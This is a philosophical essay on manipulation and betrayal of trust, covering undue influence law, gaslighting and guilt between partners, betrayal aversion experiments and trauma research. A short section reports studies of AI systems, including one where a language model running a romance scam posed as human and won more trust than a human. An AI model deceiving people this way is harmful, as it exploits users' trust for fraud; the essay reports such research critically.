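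Keren (2023), in *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence*, argues that courts should extend undue influence beyond close relationships to every kind of manipulative contracting. This would protect many people who now have no remedy. But if courts stopped requiring trust or ascendancy, they would have less reason to shift the burden of proof, because a bad bargain between strangers is weak evidence of manipulation.

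### What the doctrine protects

Scholars disagree about what justifies setting these transactions aside. Peter Birks and Nyuk Yin Chin argue in *On the Nature of Undue Influence* (1997) that the problem is the claimant's excessive dependence on the other person, which impairs her judgement. In their view, the other person need not have wickedly exploited her. Bigwood emphasises the stronger party's conduct and treats the weaker party as a victim of his misuse of power. Mindy Chen-Wishart thinks the problem is abuse of the relationship.

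All three views can explain why the adviser's original conduct was wrong, but they disagree about someone who means well and gains nothing. Suppose he takes no commission and persuades the client to give her whole $200,000 to a hospice he has no connection to. He thinks the gift will make her happy, and he hasn't noticed that after ten years she agrees to whatever he suggests.

Birks and Chin think the gift should not stand if she was too dependent on him to judge for herself, even if his intentions were good. Several courts have taken a similar view. In a case reported in Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, a woman defending a gift stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. The court replied that it intervenes on grounds of public policy, to stop the influence that comes with trust from disadvantaging the victim. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for some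 Commonwealth countries, later cited Birks and Chin in a passage reproduced by 33 Bedford Row, a set of barristers' chambers. The Privy Council held that judges can explain why they set transactions aside without classifying undue influence as a civil wrong.

But it seems odd to call the client's judgement impaired when she did what most people do with an adviser they have good reason to trust. It is also unclear why panic caused by a stranger should not count, since it can distort her judgement just as badly. Birks and Chin could answer that panic differs from dependence on a person, but they would then need to explain why the difference matters. The obvious explanation is that dependence arises in a relationship where she is entitled to expect more than she could from a stranger.

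The hospice case is harder for Bigwood, because he holds that exploitation must be deliberate or at least reckless, and this adviser did not realise how much power he had. But Bigwood accepts that in unconscionable dealing cases, courts also help people when the stronger party merely ought to have known of their disadvantage. He calls this "transactional neglect". If we apply this idea to undue influence, the adviser was at fault for not sending the client to someone independent before she gave away her savings, and so was the mother superior for not letting Miss Allcard take outside advice.

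Neglect is a less convincing explanation of *Hartigan*, an Australian case that Allen describes. A Hare Krishna follower gave her family home, worth $87,000, to the founders of a Hare Krishna community. They could perhaps have refused the house, but they had hardly neglected to warn her, since they had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching about giving. The judge found no impropriety on their part but still set the gift aside.

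Allen reports that Chen-Wishart calls *Allcard* a "clean case" because nobody had obviously influenced Miss Allcard unlawfully, but thinks a court should still have inferred undue influence if Miss Allcard had sued in time. Chen-Wishart's approach plausibly explains the hospice case. The client let the adviser manage her savings so that he would provide for her future, and he used that position to promote a cause of his own choosing. A stranger who made the same appeal for the hospice would not have abused such a relationship.

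This seems the best of the three explanations, but it depends on being able to say what a relationship is for. Giving up property was part of the purpose of joining the sisterhood. Allen complains that judges who look for ordinary motives will tend to treat religious gifts with suspicion, even when the donor's faith fully explains them. Chen-Wishart's view is easier to defend if it requires only safeguards that the members themselves could accept. For example, a sisterhood that believes in poverty can still let a new sister talk to a lawyer before she gives everything away.

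### When there is no transaction to undo

The doctrine of undue influence mainly provides a remedy for people who have made a gift or a contract. If a woman's partner keeps her from taking a job abroad by reminding her of what he gave up for her, she may lose a career, but the doctrine does little for her because there is no gift or contract for a court to set aside.

The concept of undue influence has some use outside property and contracts. *Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities* (2021) also compares approaches to decisions about health and accommodation. If a man's sister has pressed him into refusing treatment or moving house, there is at least a definite decision to examine. Such a decision is much harder to find when manipulation gradually makes someone give up her friends or lose confidence in her own judgement.

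The doctrine can also miss money taken through manipulation in small amounts. Lindley required some proof of actual influence when a gift was small. A nephew who coaxes $50 a week out of his aunt will have taken $26,000 after ten years, though no single payment would call for explanation. A judge might look at the payments together, but first someone would have to notice the pattern and bring a claim.

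Even a claimant who wins may recover only part of what she lost. Miss Allcard could have recovered the railway stock if she had sued in time, but she could not have regained the nine years she spent in the sisterhood.

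## Manipulation between friends, partners and relatives

Friends, partners and relatives may manipulate each other more than strangers do. *Manipulative Actions* observes that many of the wrongs people do to friends and loved ones are forms of manipulation, and that people who would never assault or steal from one another often manipulate one another. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* likewise says that manipulation thrives in close relationships.

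### What intimacy gives a manipulator

The adviser in the earlier example played on a fear of market crashes that most savers share. A husband can exploit fears particular to his wife. He may know that she dreads growing old alone, because she told him so one night when she needed comfort. He can also put pressure on her by withdrawing his affection, which a stranger cannot do.

A partner is often the only other witness to what happens in a relationship. Couples settle on a shared account of their past, and it is usually sensible for each to rely on the other's memory. But if one partner insists that a quarrel never took place, the other may have nobody else to ask.

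Leaving is also hard, since partners may share a home, children and friends. Friends have less to divide, though Leib remarks in *Friends as Fiduciaries* (2009) that a friendship anyone could end without losing anything was probably not worth much.

### Guilt

A man who wants his partner to turn down a job abroad reminds her, just when she has to decide, of what he gave up for her. The sacrifice was real, but he implies that she owes him for it and can repay him only by staying.

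The tactic works because she cares about him and assumes he is telling her how he feels, not choosing the moment for its effect. Greenspan notes that a manipulator can exploit almost any virtue in this way, including sympathy and a sense of responsibility. The woman had thought the job would be good for them both, but now she suspects she was being selfish. Next time she may dismiss her own wishes before he says anything.

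Guilt is sometimes the right response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative. If the couple had agreed to take turns putting their careers first, and it was now his turn, his reminder would simply give her a reason to stay.

Klenk separates the cases by defining manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator does not choose his method for its power to reveal reasons to the other person. Suppose she answers that he could come too and return to the career he gave up. If he brought up his sacrifice because it bore on the decision, he should take the offer seriously. If he drops the subject and finds another grievance, he was probably just using whatever worked.

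### Emotional blackmail

In one of Klenk's examples, Carola has been married for years to Mark, a horrible cook who takes rejection badly. At lunch he tells her he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he cooked.

Mark names a harm to himself and makes it depend on what she does, which works as a threat against her because she loves him. If a stranger in a restaurant said the same thing, she would be alarmed, but she would call for help and leave the food. She also cannot safely find out whether Mark means it. The condition about lunch makes this blackmail. If he were in despair and told her so, he would be asking for help, and she would want to know.

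Trust plays a smaller part here than it does with guilt. Carola can see exactly what Mark is doing, and she may no longer trust him at all. But she presumably let herself become so attached to him because she did not expect him to use the attachment against her. In that sense he abuses the trust she placed in him long ago.

She still knows the food is bad, so the threat need not make her doubt her judgement of the facts, but she may lose confidence that she can act on it. After enough of these lunches, she may also find it less humiliating to believe his demands are reasonable than to admit that she always gives in.

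### Gaslighting

The word "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*. In the play, as Kirk-Giannini recounts in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, a husband goes out to secretly search the apartment above for jewels. His wife notices the gas lights dim when he goes out, and he tries to convince her that she cannot trust her own perception.

The philosopher Kate Abramson has given the most influential account of gaslighting. "Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting" (2014) describes it as emotional manipulation in which someone tries, consciously or not, to make another person feel that her reactions, memories or beliefs are completely groundless. In *On Gaslighting* (2024), Abramson distinguishes it from merely lying. A husband who falsely says he was at work needs his wife to be wrong about one fact, while a gaslighter wants her to think she cannot judge the facts at all.

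University at Buffalo course notes on Abramson's paper present gaslighting as a way for the gaslighter to defend himself. In Abramson's view, he cannot bear to be challenged, and a victim who no longer trusts her own judgement cannot challenge him. He may therefore gaslight her even if he has no crime to hide.

Suppose a wife tells her husband that he humiliated her in front of their friends at dinner. He denies it and attributes her complaint to some fault in her, such as being oversensitive or having drunk too much. He does the same after other dinners, and eventually she asks him what happened before she decides what she remembers. The London Review of Books' *I suppose I must have* lists ridicule and deliberately confusing statements among the usual techniques of gaslighting, and says that the gaslighter's anger quickly gives way to excessive affection.

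When a husband lies to his wife about something she remembers, her trust in him makes it more attractive to believe that she is mistaken than that he is lying. She would readily believe that a stranger was lying, but to believe it of her husband she would have to rethink her marriage, whereas accepting that she is mistaken seems to require doubting only one memory. His affection afterwards looks like further evidence that he means well. Each time she decides that she was mistaken, she has one more apparent mistake to remember the next time she has to decide whether to believe him.

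Philosophers disagree about how far gaslighting is a matter of evidence. *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (Spear, 2020) describes it as an attack on a person's conception of herself as an independent source of judgement, and objects to Abramson's denial that its epistemic side, which concerns knowledge and belief, is crucial. Spear seems right about the victim. If her husband has usually been reliable, his disagreement is some evidence that she is wrong, and it isn't foolish to take it into account. But Abramson's emphasis on manipulation fits the husband better, since he would go on denying what happened whatever evidence his wife produced.

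### Are friends fiduciaries?

Leib argues that close friends owe each other duties like those an adviser owes a client. In his main example, John and David, friends since college, have talked for four years about starting an environmentally friendly drinks company in China. Neither has acted on the idea or asked the other to keep it secret. David then pitches it to a wealthy acquaintance, who sets up the company and gives David a consulting contract worth $1 million. John finds out from the label on an iced tea in Beijing.

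They had no contract, and John doubts he could claim theft or a breach of intellectual property. Leib thinks fiduciary law describes John's complaint much better. Friends confide in each other, give each other wide discretion and cannot monitor how the other uses it without damaging the friendship, so they have many opportunities to abuse that trust. Leib recommends the fiduciary's duties of loyalty, care, candour, confidentiality and good faith as rules of thumb for friends, and says we should not unduly influence our friends to act against their own interests. He thinks seeing themselves as "moral" fiduciaries would make people better friends, even if courts refused to enforce the duties. He reports that American courts are inconsistent about this and that some have denied outright that friends are fiduciaries.

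One objection to treating friends as fiduciaries is that friendship is mutual. Leib answers that a lawyer and an accountant can each act for the other. But they act on separate matters, the accountant's lawsuit and the lawyer's tax return. If two friends want the same job and each has to put the other first, neither can apply. In real life both apply, and the friendship survives if they are open about it.

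Friends are also allowed to be partial in ways that trustees are not. A woman with a spare concert ticket can give it to her sister instead of her friend, or sell it and keep the money. If she meets her next employer at the friend's party, nobody thinks she owes the friend her salary under the no-profit rule.

Friendship also has no defined purpose. A court can ask whether an adviser used a client's savings to provide for the client, but it is hard to say what a friend's influence is for. Velasco warns more generally that fiduciary law is very demanding and often does not quite work when lawyers extend it to new areas. In *Huck and Jim and Law*, a review of Leib's later book on friendship, Posner predicts that readers will think anyone who wants the law to regulate friendship doesn't understand friendship.

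Leib accepts that mutual vulnerability may call for different duties, and he wants courts to intervene only in certain contexts, such as business dealings between friends. He answers the worry that legal duties would drive out trust by arguing that people still marry even though marriage carries heavy legal duties.

Duties of confidentiality and candour therefore suit friendship better than a duty of selflessness does. The woman's partner may say, "Please don't go, I'd be miserable without you," entirely for his own sake, whereas an adviser who begged a client to keep her money with him because he needed the fees would be behaving badly. Intimates may press their own interests on each other, and often should, since a couple can hardly decide anything well if one of them hides what he wants. However, the partner may not exploit the woman's trust to advance his own interests. This duty is narrower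 than an adviser's duty of loyalty, but it applies to far more of her life.

### The case for harmless manipulation

Buss doubts that there is much wrong with manipulation in love. *Much Ado About Truth* (Martin and Strudler, 2012) sets out her argument as it applies to deception. A person acts autonomously if she makes the choice she sees as justified in her circumstances. Deceiving her does not prevent her from doing that, so if the deception is wrong, it must be for some reason other than a violation of her autonomy. Autonomy also cannot require desires that nobody else has influenced, because everyone who falls in love does so partly under the influence of the person they love.

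Manipulation is common in courtship. People dress up, hide how keen they are and arrange meetings that seem accidental, and many happy couples began like this. Tillman, in *Ethical Seduction*, notes that we sometimes want others to sweep us off our feet. Cohen similarly says that manipulation can make social life in general smoother. Greenspan herself sees nothing wrong with dropping hints or steering a conversation towards a favourite topic, although she adds that too much delicate handling can be insulting.

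A good reason to reject the claim that all manipulation between intimates betrays trust is that it would condemn a great deal of ordinary kindness and flirtation. But that doesn't mean lovers may do as they like. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues from autonomy that some seduction is presumptively immoral even without force, fraud or exploitation of someone's desperate circumstances.

Buss and her critics both discuss Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, in which Johannes feigns love to make Cordelia fall in love with him, then abandons her. On Buss's criterion, Cordelia's choice is autonomous because she sees it as justified. Martin and Strudler disagree. They argue that Cordelia trusted Johannes to be truthful about himself, which gave him control over the beliefs her decision depended on, and that he compromised her autonomy by betraying that trust.

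In their argument, the betrayal explains the loss of autonomy, rather than the reverse. Even if Buss is right that Cordelia's autonomy was never affected, Johannes still courted her trust and used it against her, so betrayal could still explain how he wronged her. Buss's argument is therefore a greater problem for the autonomy view of manipulation than for the claim about trust.

Martin and Strudler also describe a case that poses a difficulty for their own view. A woman returning from military duty in Iraq asks a friend to get her husband to the airport without telling him why. The friend invents a story, and the husband is delighted to find his wife there. Someone he trusts has lied to him, but nobody has wronged him, so deceiving a person who trusts you is not always a betrayal.

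### Cheering up a friend and feigning illness

The obvious reply to Buss and Cohen is that people in close relationships accept only some kinds of influence from each other. It is hard to say where that acceptance ends, since few couples discuss it.

Suppose a man is miserable after losing his job. To cheer him up, his friend asks him to help her choose a bicycle, which she could easily do alone, and keeps the conversation on things he is good at. The plan would fail if she announced it, but he would probably be touched if he found out a week later. She relied on his liking to be useful, which he would not mind, so she seems to pass Baier's expressibility test. Greenspan's idea that relationships have terms leads to the same conclusion, because friends normally have permission to cheer each other up.

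*On Leaving Well Enough Alone* points out that some attempts to make people feel better are objectionable too. If the friend falsely told him that his old firm was about to rehire him, he might stop applying for other jobs. If his father had just died, he might want to grieve, and might resent her for distracting him.

Suppose a woman tells her partner that she is leaving, and he falsely says that a doctor has found something wrong with his heart. She stays to look after him. He fails Baier's test because he relied on her false belief that he was ill, which would not survive disclosure. He could say that he relied only on her kindness, which she is proud of, but that would leave out the false belief.

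Partners look after each other in illness without asking for a doctor's letter, and he used this understanding to keep her from leaving. Her acceptance of his influence counts partly because she is free to leave. He could not reply that she had accepted this sort of thing by living with him, because he was interfering with her decision about whether to stay. If he really were ill and told her, he might influence her just as strongly, but he would be giving her a fact that she was entitled to weigh.

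The two tests can give different results. Greenspan describes a professor whose colleagues put her in charge of a female candidate's tenure decision because they do not want to be seen criticising the candidate themselves. She may know exactly why they chose her, value the high standards they are exploiting and agree with their verdict, yet resent being their puppet. Families do this too, as when brothers leave it to their outspoken sister to tell their father that he must stop driving. The arrangement survives disclosure, but she can fairly complain that they made her do the unpleasant part. Greenspan's approach accounts for her complaint, while Baier's test does not. However, the stronger partner in a couple may have imposed the terms of the relationship, so it isn't enough that he keeps to them.

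### Dependence and unequal power

When two partners depend on each other about equally, a sulk may be little more than a bad habit. Each can recognise it, complain, or sulk back. If only he has an income, his sulk may remind her that he could stop paying the rent.

The person with more money or status does not always have more power. A man who depends on a woman for everything may still control her by threatening to hurt himself. The person who cleans an elderly woman's house may have power over her, even though she owns the house.

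Mackenzie (2020), in *Vulnerability, Insecurity and the Pathologies of Trust and Distrust*, explains how such power can grow. Some vulnerability is inherent in being human, since everyone has a body and needs other people. Some is situational, arising from circumstances such as isolation or poverty. Oppressive or dysfunctional relationships, remediable injustice and even well-meant attempts to help can cause a kind of situational vulnerability that she calls pathogenic.

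Her example is Ruth, a widow in her seventies in Fiona McFarlane's novel *The Night Guest*. Ruth lives alone by the sea and sometimes thinks she hears a tiger in the house at night. A stranger named Frida arrives and says the government has sent her to help for an hour a day. She soon takes over Ruth's shopping, banking and medication, then moves in and insists that Ruth invited her. At first she mocks Ruth about the tiger. Later she appears with bloodied arms, says it clawed her, and locks Ruth indoors for her own protection. In the end she takes Ruth to the bank to write a very large cheque.

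Ruth was frail and lonely before Frida came, but Frida made her far more dependent. The adviser found a fear his client already had, whereas Frida helped produce the confusion she exploited. Ruth is sometimes certain that Frida is lying, but she finds it hard to believe that Frida would lie to her, so she wonders whether her own mind is failing. By the end she thinks she probably never trusted Frida, but "then she didn't trust herself".

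When a reviewer asked whether Ruth trusted Frida or only depended on her, Mackenzie replied that Frida herself admits to betraying Ruth. This is not conclusive, since Frida could be wrong about what she did. Hawley's account gives a better answer. Frida took on Ruth's care and Ruth relied on her for it, so Frida could betray her even when Ruth suspected her motives.

Ruth's gratitude to Frida is also poor evidence that she accepted Frida's influence, because Frida had made it so hard for her to refuse. The same goes for a wife who says that she doesn't mind her husband's rages, if he has driven away everyone she might have compared him with. Between roughly equal partners, a shrug or a laugh may well show that no harm was done, but such signs are weaker evidence the more one partner has made the other dependent.

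Other relatives can make things worse. Ruth's son Jeffrey finds it convenient to trust Frida, even when she controls his telephone calls to his mother. He could also have made the opposite mistake by taking over Ruth's money and moving her into a home without asking her, which would have left her as dependent on him as she was on Frida. Mackenzie holds that people who intervene should try to restore as much of the vulnerable person's autonomy as they can. For Ruth, that might have meant regular visits and someone independent to go through the bank statements with her, while she kept deciding who came into her house.

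## How betrayal changes the harm

A burglar who stole as much money as Frida got at the bank would not have left Ruth doubting her own mind. The same manipulation may do more damage when it comes from someone the victim trusts. It may succeed more often, go unnoticed longer, affect more parts of her life, and leave her less able to trust other people or herself. Researchers have measured some of these effects much better than others.

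### Success, delay and reach

CREST's *The science of betrayal*, a guide for security practitioners, notes that many criminals build trust with their victims in order to betray it. They probably wouldn't make that effort if a cold approach worked as well. But people sometimes comply with an adviser they distrust, as the passengers did when they chose a lottery more often after learning that the man recommending it would get a bonus. Compliance rates therefore don't show how much of the compliance came from trust.

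Delay is hard to study because nobody can count the manipulations that victims never discover, but its cost is easier to work out. If the client buys the expensive fund from a stranger, checks the charges after a year and switches back, she will be about $4,900 short at the end of the 20 years. That is roughly a tenth of what she loses if she buys it from an adviser she trusts and doesn't check for ten years.

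Reach, meaning how much of the victim's life the manipulator influences, is even harder to measure. The stranger affects one decision, while an adviser of ten years may also influence the client's will, her mortgage and her loans to her children. Frida came to control most of Ruth's daily life.

### Treason, day care and airbags

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published experiments in 2003 on how people react when someone causes the harm he was supposed to prevent. According to *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015), people saw treason as a greater betrayal when a military officer committed it than when an orchestra conductor did. They also favoured harsher punishment for criminals who had a duty to protect their victims, such as a day care worker who abuses a child. These judgements may partly reflect expected damage, since an officer usually has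 more valuable secrets to sell than a conductor.

Koehler and Gershoff also asked people to choose between two cars at the same price. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill them. Over two-thirds chose the first car. In a control condition that offered a plain choice between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, people chose the lower risk, so they had not misunderstood the numbers. Koehler and Gershoff ran similar studies with vaccines and smoke alarms.

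In *Moral heuristics*, Sunstein (2005) thinks that people who choose the first car are misapplying a sensible rule of thumb, which is to punish betrayals of trust and not reward them. The rule works well for babysitters. A family robbed by its babysitter may never feel comfortable with another one, so it loses more than a family robbed by a burglar. But an airbag is only a product, and he argues that people should buy it if it lowers their total risk.

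In a reply printed with Sunstein's article, Koehler and Gershoff defend the buyers. An airbag that kills a driver can make the driver's family and friends deeply mistrustful of car makers and safety agencies, and may make people feel more vulnerable in general. In one of their studies, people's negative emotions about an exploding airbag depended partly on a sense that the social order was breaking down.

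People who choose the first car may be right that a death caused by an airbag does extra damage, but that damage would have to be enormous to justify their choice. Out of 10,000 drivers in serious accidents, 200 would die in the first car. In the second, 100 would die from the impact and one from the airbag. The first car is the better choice only if that one death is worse than 100 others.

Later experiments suggest that much of the aversion is emotional. *Safety First* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reports five studies, which according to Time had between 120 and 246 participants each. People were more willing to choose the safer product when they saw positive imagery or a visual display of the risks. They were also more willing when choosing for someone else, although Sunstein had predicted that this would make little difference. The aversion was weaker with an intuitive style of thinking,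 which is hard to reconcile with Sunstein's view that quick intuition causes the error.

The effect also appears outside the original experiments. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022), a preregistered study, presented 888 Americans with hypothetical vaccine choices in March 2021. It found that over a third were averse to betrayal, which reduced vaccine acceptance by 8–26%.

### Relying on a person or on chance

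Economists have tried to measure the harm of betrayal separately from the loss of money. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) paired players and let the first choose between a certain $10 and taking a risk on the second, who could either split $30 equally or keep $22 and leave the first player $8. Each first player had to state what proportion of second players would have to split the money equally before he would take the risk.

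In another version, chance decided between the same two outcomes, and the second player simply received her share. In a third, the first player faced the same lottery alone. Someone who cares only about his average winnings should demand the same probability *p* of the good outcome in every version:

15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 10, so *p* = 2/7, or about 29%

The 31 people who had to rely on another player demanded 54% on average. The 29 who relied on chance, with a second player looking on, demanded 32%, and the 25 who faced the lottery alone demanded 37%. Among the second players, 29% actually chose to split the money.

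These averages allow a rough estimate, in dollars, of the harm betrayal adds. For someone otherwise indifferent to risk, demanding 54% amounts to valuing the $8 outcome at about $4.10, while demanding 32% amounts to valuing it at about $7.65. The betrayal would then hurt about as much as losing another $3.50.

The gap could also exist because the players disliked giving up control to another person or having to judge whether a stranger was honest. Bohnet and Zeckhauser reply that in other experiments, employers paid to punish employees who had taken a high wage and then shirked. A desire to punish fits anger at betrayal better than it fits a dislike of losing control.

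*Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, later reported experiments in six countries, which again found that people were generally less willing to take a risk on a person than on chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the gap at 10 to 20 percent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. *The Elasticity of Trust*, by Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser, found that changes in the likelihood and cost of betrayal affected trust more in Switzerland and the United States than in Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates.

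A more serious doubt is that the result may reflect loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Players who expected better odds from people than from an urn of marbles may have felt the same odds as a loss only when they came from people. Aimone and colleagues addressed this by having 56 students play both versions. The students knew that the odds in each came from the same group of players. They demanded odds of 53.5% from a person and 49.4% from chance, a gap of about 4 points, compared with 22 in the original experiment.

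The average effect is small, but people differ widely. Twenty-five of the students demanded better odds when the outcome depended on a person than when it depended on chance, 18 did the reverse, and 13 treated the two alike. Bohnet and Zeckhauser had expected betrayal aversion to be universal. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) also reopened the question of whether people take fewer risks with each other than in gambles.

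The experiment in *What you don't know won't hurt you* isolated betrayal aversion by keeping the chance of betrayal the same and varying whether investors could find out that their own partner had betrayed them. The possibility of finding out reduced investment by about a third. So a good part of what people want to avoid seems to be the knowledge that someone betrayed them, and a client who never learns what her adviser did is spared that. But Aimone and colleagues describe evidence that people betray more often when they know their victims will not find out.

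All of these games compare a person with chance, and the person is an anonymous stranger who is playing for a few dollars and has not invited anyone to rely on him. The games support the idea that betrayal adds a harm of its own, but they do not show that this harm is greater when the betrayer is an old friend or a trusted adviser.

### Abuse by someone close

Trauma research compares abuse by people close to the victim with abuse by strangers. The psychologist Jennifer Freyd's betrayal trauma theory begins with a child whose caregiver abuses her. She needs the caregiver to survive, so fully recognising the abuse could endanger her. According to the theory, dissociating, or mentally cutting herself off from what is happening, can be adaptive. If this is right, a victim may fail to notice a betrayal not only because she thinks well of the betrayer but also because she depends on him.

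*Betrayal Trauma and Gender Differences in Posttraumatic Stress* surveyed 1,041 college students and 199 other adults. Traumas high in betrayal, such as abuse by someone close, were more strongly associated with posttraumatic stress than traumas low in betrayal. The study also considers whether women's more frequent experience of such abuse helps explain their higher rates of posttraumatic stress disorder.

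It is difficult to tell how much of this association comes from betrayal. Parents and partners have far more opportunity than strangers to repeat the abuse, and may do so for years. A child abused at home may also be much younger than someone attacked by a stranger. Any of these differences could make the outcome worse even if betrayal added nothing.

Researchers have tried to separate some of these factors. Martin, Cromer and colleagues, in *The Role of Cumulative Trauma, Betrayal, and Appraisals in Understanding Trauma Symptomatology*, asked 273 students about their experiences and counted how many different types of trauma each had suffered at low, moderate and high levels of betrayal. These counts measure the variety of trauma but not how often each type occurred. Kelley, Weathers and colleagues (2012) found that betrayal still predicted the severity of posttraumatic symptoms after they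 allowed for injury, type of trauma and perceived threat to life. This makes it less likely that abuse by close others only looks worse because it is more violent, but does not rule out effects of duration or age.

The measure of betrayal is also crude. Martin and colleagues infer it from how close the victim was to the perpetrator, so a child who had never trusted a violent father would still count as a victim of high betrayal. The low-betrayal category often includes accidents and natural disasters, which involve no wrongdoer. Many of the studies also rely on a single set of questionnaires. *Betrayal trauma* (2012), for example, used questionnaires to measure past trauma and psychological and physical symptoms in 185 undergraduates. Someone who is already unwell may remember or describe her past differently.

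Other people's reactions can add to the damage. *The association between social support and posttraumatic stress symptoms among survivors* (Tirone, Orlowska and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of betrayal trauma studies, suggests that support from others may be especially protective after a traumatic betrayal by an intimate partner. Victims who received negative reactions when they told someone about the trauma had more symptoms. The meta-analysis does not compare close abusers with strangers, but its findings suggest that betrayal could also do harm because the betrayer may be the person the victim would normally turn to for support.

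Nearly all of this research concerns abuse, and manipulation is at most part of what the victims suffered. Psychological abuse by a partner may well include gaslighting, so the findings are relevant to a husband who makes his wife doubt her memory. They are much less relevant to an adviser who frightens a client into the wrong fund. The client may become wary of advisers or stop trusting her own judgement of people, but there is no reason to expect symptoms like those of a child abused by a parent.

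### Betrayal by a person and by an AI

A few recent studies examine how people react when an AI system lets them down. *When Trust Collides* (2025) used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. In the study, 83.3% of participants condemned betrayal more when the opponent was a large language model, the technology behind modern chatbots, than when it was an AI following fixed rules. To some, the language model's betrayal seemed more deliberate.

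People may not see it as betrayal when an AI uses what they have told it. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants considered an AI that reveals, after many years, that it has been using a person's information to improve itself and increase profit. Fifteen (54%) had mixed feelings, six thought the behaviour was good and six thought it was bad. Five said the user should have known better, and nobody described the AI as disloyal. These reactions may not be specific to AI, because the scenario is about data use and people might be just as forgiving of a bank that did the same.

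People can feel betrayed by the company behind an AI system. In *AI-washing* (2025), feelings of betrayal averaged 5.51 when a firm falsely denied using AI and 4.37 when its denial was true.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) comes closer to comparing an AI with a person. For seven days, participants talked to a human and to a language model, both following the same instructions for a romance scam. The model pretended to be human throughout, and participants came to trust it more than the human. This suggests that an AI can win the kind of trust a fraudster needs. The study does not show how people would feel on discovering the deception, or whether they would mind more if the deceiver turned out to be a person. To test that, researchers would need a person and an AI to betray people in the same way and then tell them which had done it, and none of these four studies did so.

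### Greater harm and harsher judgement

All of these findings are consistent with the view that betrayal only makes manipulation more harmful. Sunstein suggests that harsher punishment for betrayal may be justified because the loss of trust is an additional harm and calls for more deterrence. If so, people could be right to judge the adviser more harshly than the stranger even if both committed the same kind of wrong.

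Researchers could test people's judgements with the case of the client who dies without finding out what either man cost her. If people still blamed the adviser more, her loss would not explain the difference. But their judgement could be mistaken. In the airbag experiments, many people recoiled from a "betrayal" by a device that could not wrong anyone.

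## Whether betrayal is a distinct wrong

People blame the adviser more than the stranger, even when the client loses the same sum to each. To decide whether they are right, we need to know what the adviser did to her that the stranger did not.

### Four views of the adviser's wrong

On what I will call the harm view, a trusted manipulator is worse than an untrusted one only because he usually does more damage. Sunstein's suggestion that the loss of trust is an additional harm fits this view. O'Neil (2017), in *Betraying Trust*, explains how trust can increase the damage. If a woman trusts someone not to steal her laptop, she may not bother to back up her work, so if he steals it she loses the work as well. Her trust makes the theft more serious but does not make it a different kind of wrong.

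On the gravity view, the adviser and the stranger commit the same wrong, but the adviser's is graver even if they do equal harm. Greenspan comes close to this view when she says that manipulation violates trust more in some relationships than in others. Someone who agrees with Massimo Renzo that manipulators use people's own reasoning as a means could hold it too. The adviser arguably uses more of the client's reasoning than the stranger does, because the client had also let the adviser's judgement replace her own.

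On the two-wrongs view, the adviser manipulates the client and also betrays her. O'Neil defends a view of this kind by comparing trust with friendship. Stealing from a friend is a worse theft than stealing from a stranger, and it is also disloyal.

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), Sophie Gibert defends a reductive view, according to which manipulation is not a wrong in itself. On this view, an adviser who manipulates his client wrongs her only if he infringes some other right of hers, and she may have rights against him that she does not have against a stranger.

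### Gibert and her critics

Parmer quotes Gibert as holding that manipulation is wrong "if, only if, and because" it influences someone's practical reasoning, other than by giving them additional reasons, in a way that infringes one or more of their other rights. Gibert means rights against interference. In an extract on Soziopolis, a German social science website, she says that people sometimes call these "autonomy rights", but denies that they are rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

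Her argument relies on cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse without seeming to wrong that person. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that he will pay more for sweaters and ties afterwards. A lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity, and nobody owes him an apology.

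Parmer replies that people disagree about the ethics of advocacy and negotiation, so Gibert's intuitions about such cases are weak evidence. The missing apology is also weak evidence, since nobody apologises to a hostage taker for locking him up, even though locking people up is wrong unless it is justified. Parmer adds that people constantly complain of manipulation as such, and that Gibert needs to explain why they are so often mistaken.

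Renzo also criticises Gibert's view in *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025). He holds that a manipulator who turns someone's reasoning to his own ends has already wronged her, so there is no need to look for another right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Gibert's view requires an infringed right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and independent reason to think that each of these rights exists.

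The second task is difficult in one of Gibert's own cases. Molly and Sue both like Tom. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only dated tall men, hoping that Tom, who is not tall, will conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert assumes a right against being misled while arguing there is no right against being manipulated.

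The stranger is much like Molly. What he says about crashes is true, but he wants the client to infer that the new fund is safer. If she has a right not to be misled, both the stranger and the adviser infringe it. The adviser also infringes her right that he use his judgement for her benefit. She has that right because he told her to leave it to him. Calling it ad hoc would be unfair, since there are good reasons to believe in it that have nothing to do with manipulation.

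The reductive view has more difficulty with intimate relationships. When a man keeps his partner from taking a job abroad by reminding her of his sacrifices, he tells her the truth and she is still free to go. She may have a right that he not use her guilt this way, but that looks very much like a right not to be manipulated.

### How trust itself can be betrayed

O'Neil points out that philosophers have mostly explained why trust makes people ready to *feel* betrayed. He wants to explain how trusting someone can enable that person to commit a wrong they could not have committed otherwise.

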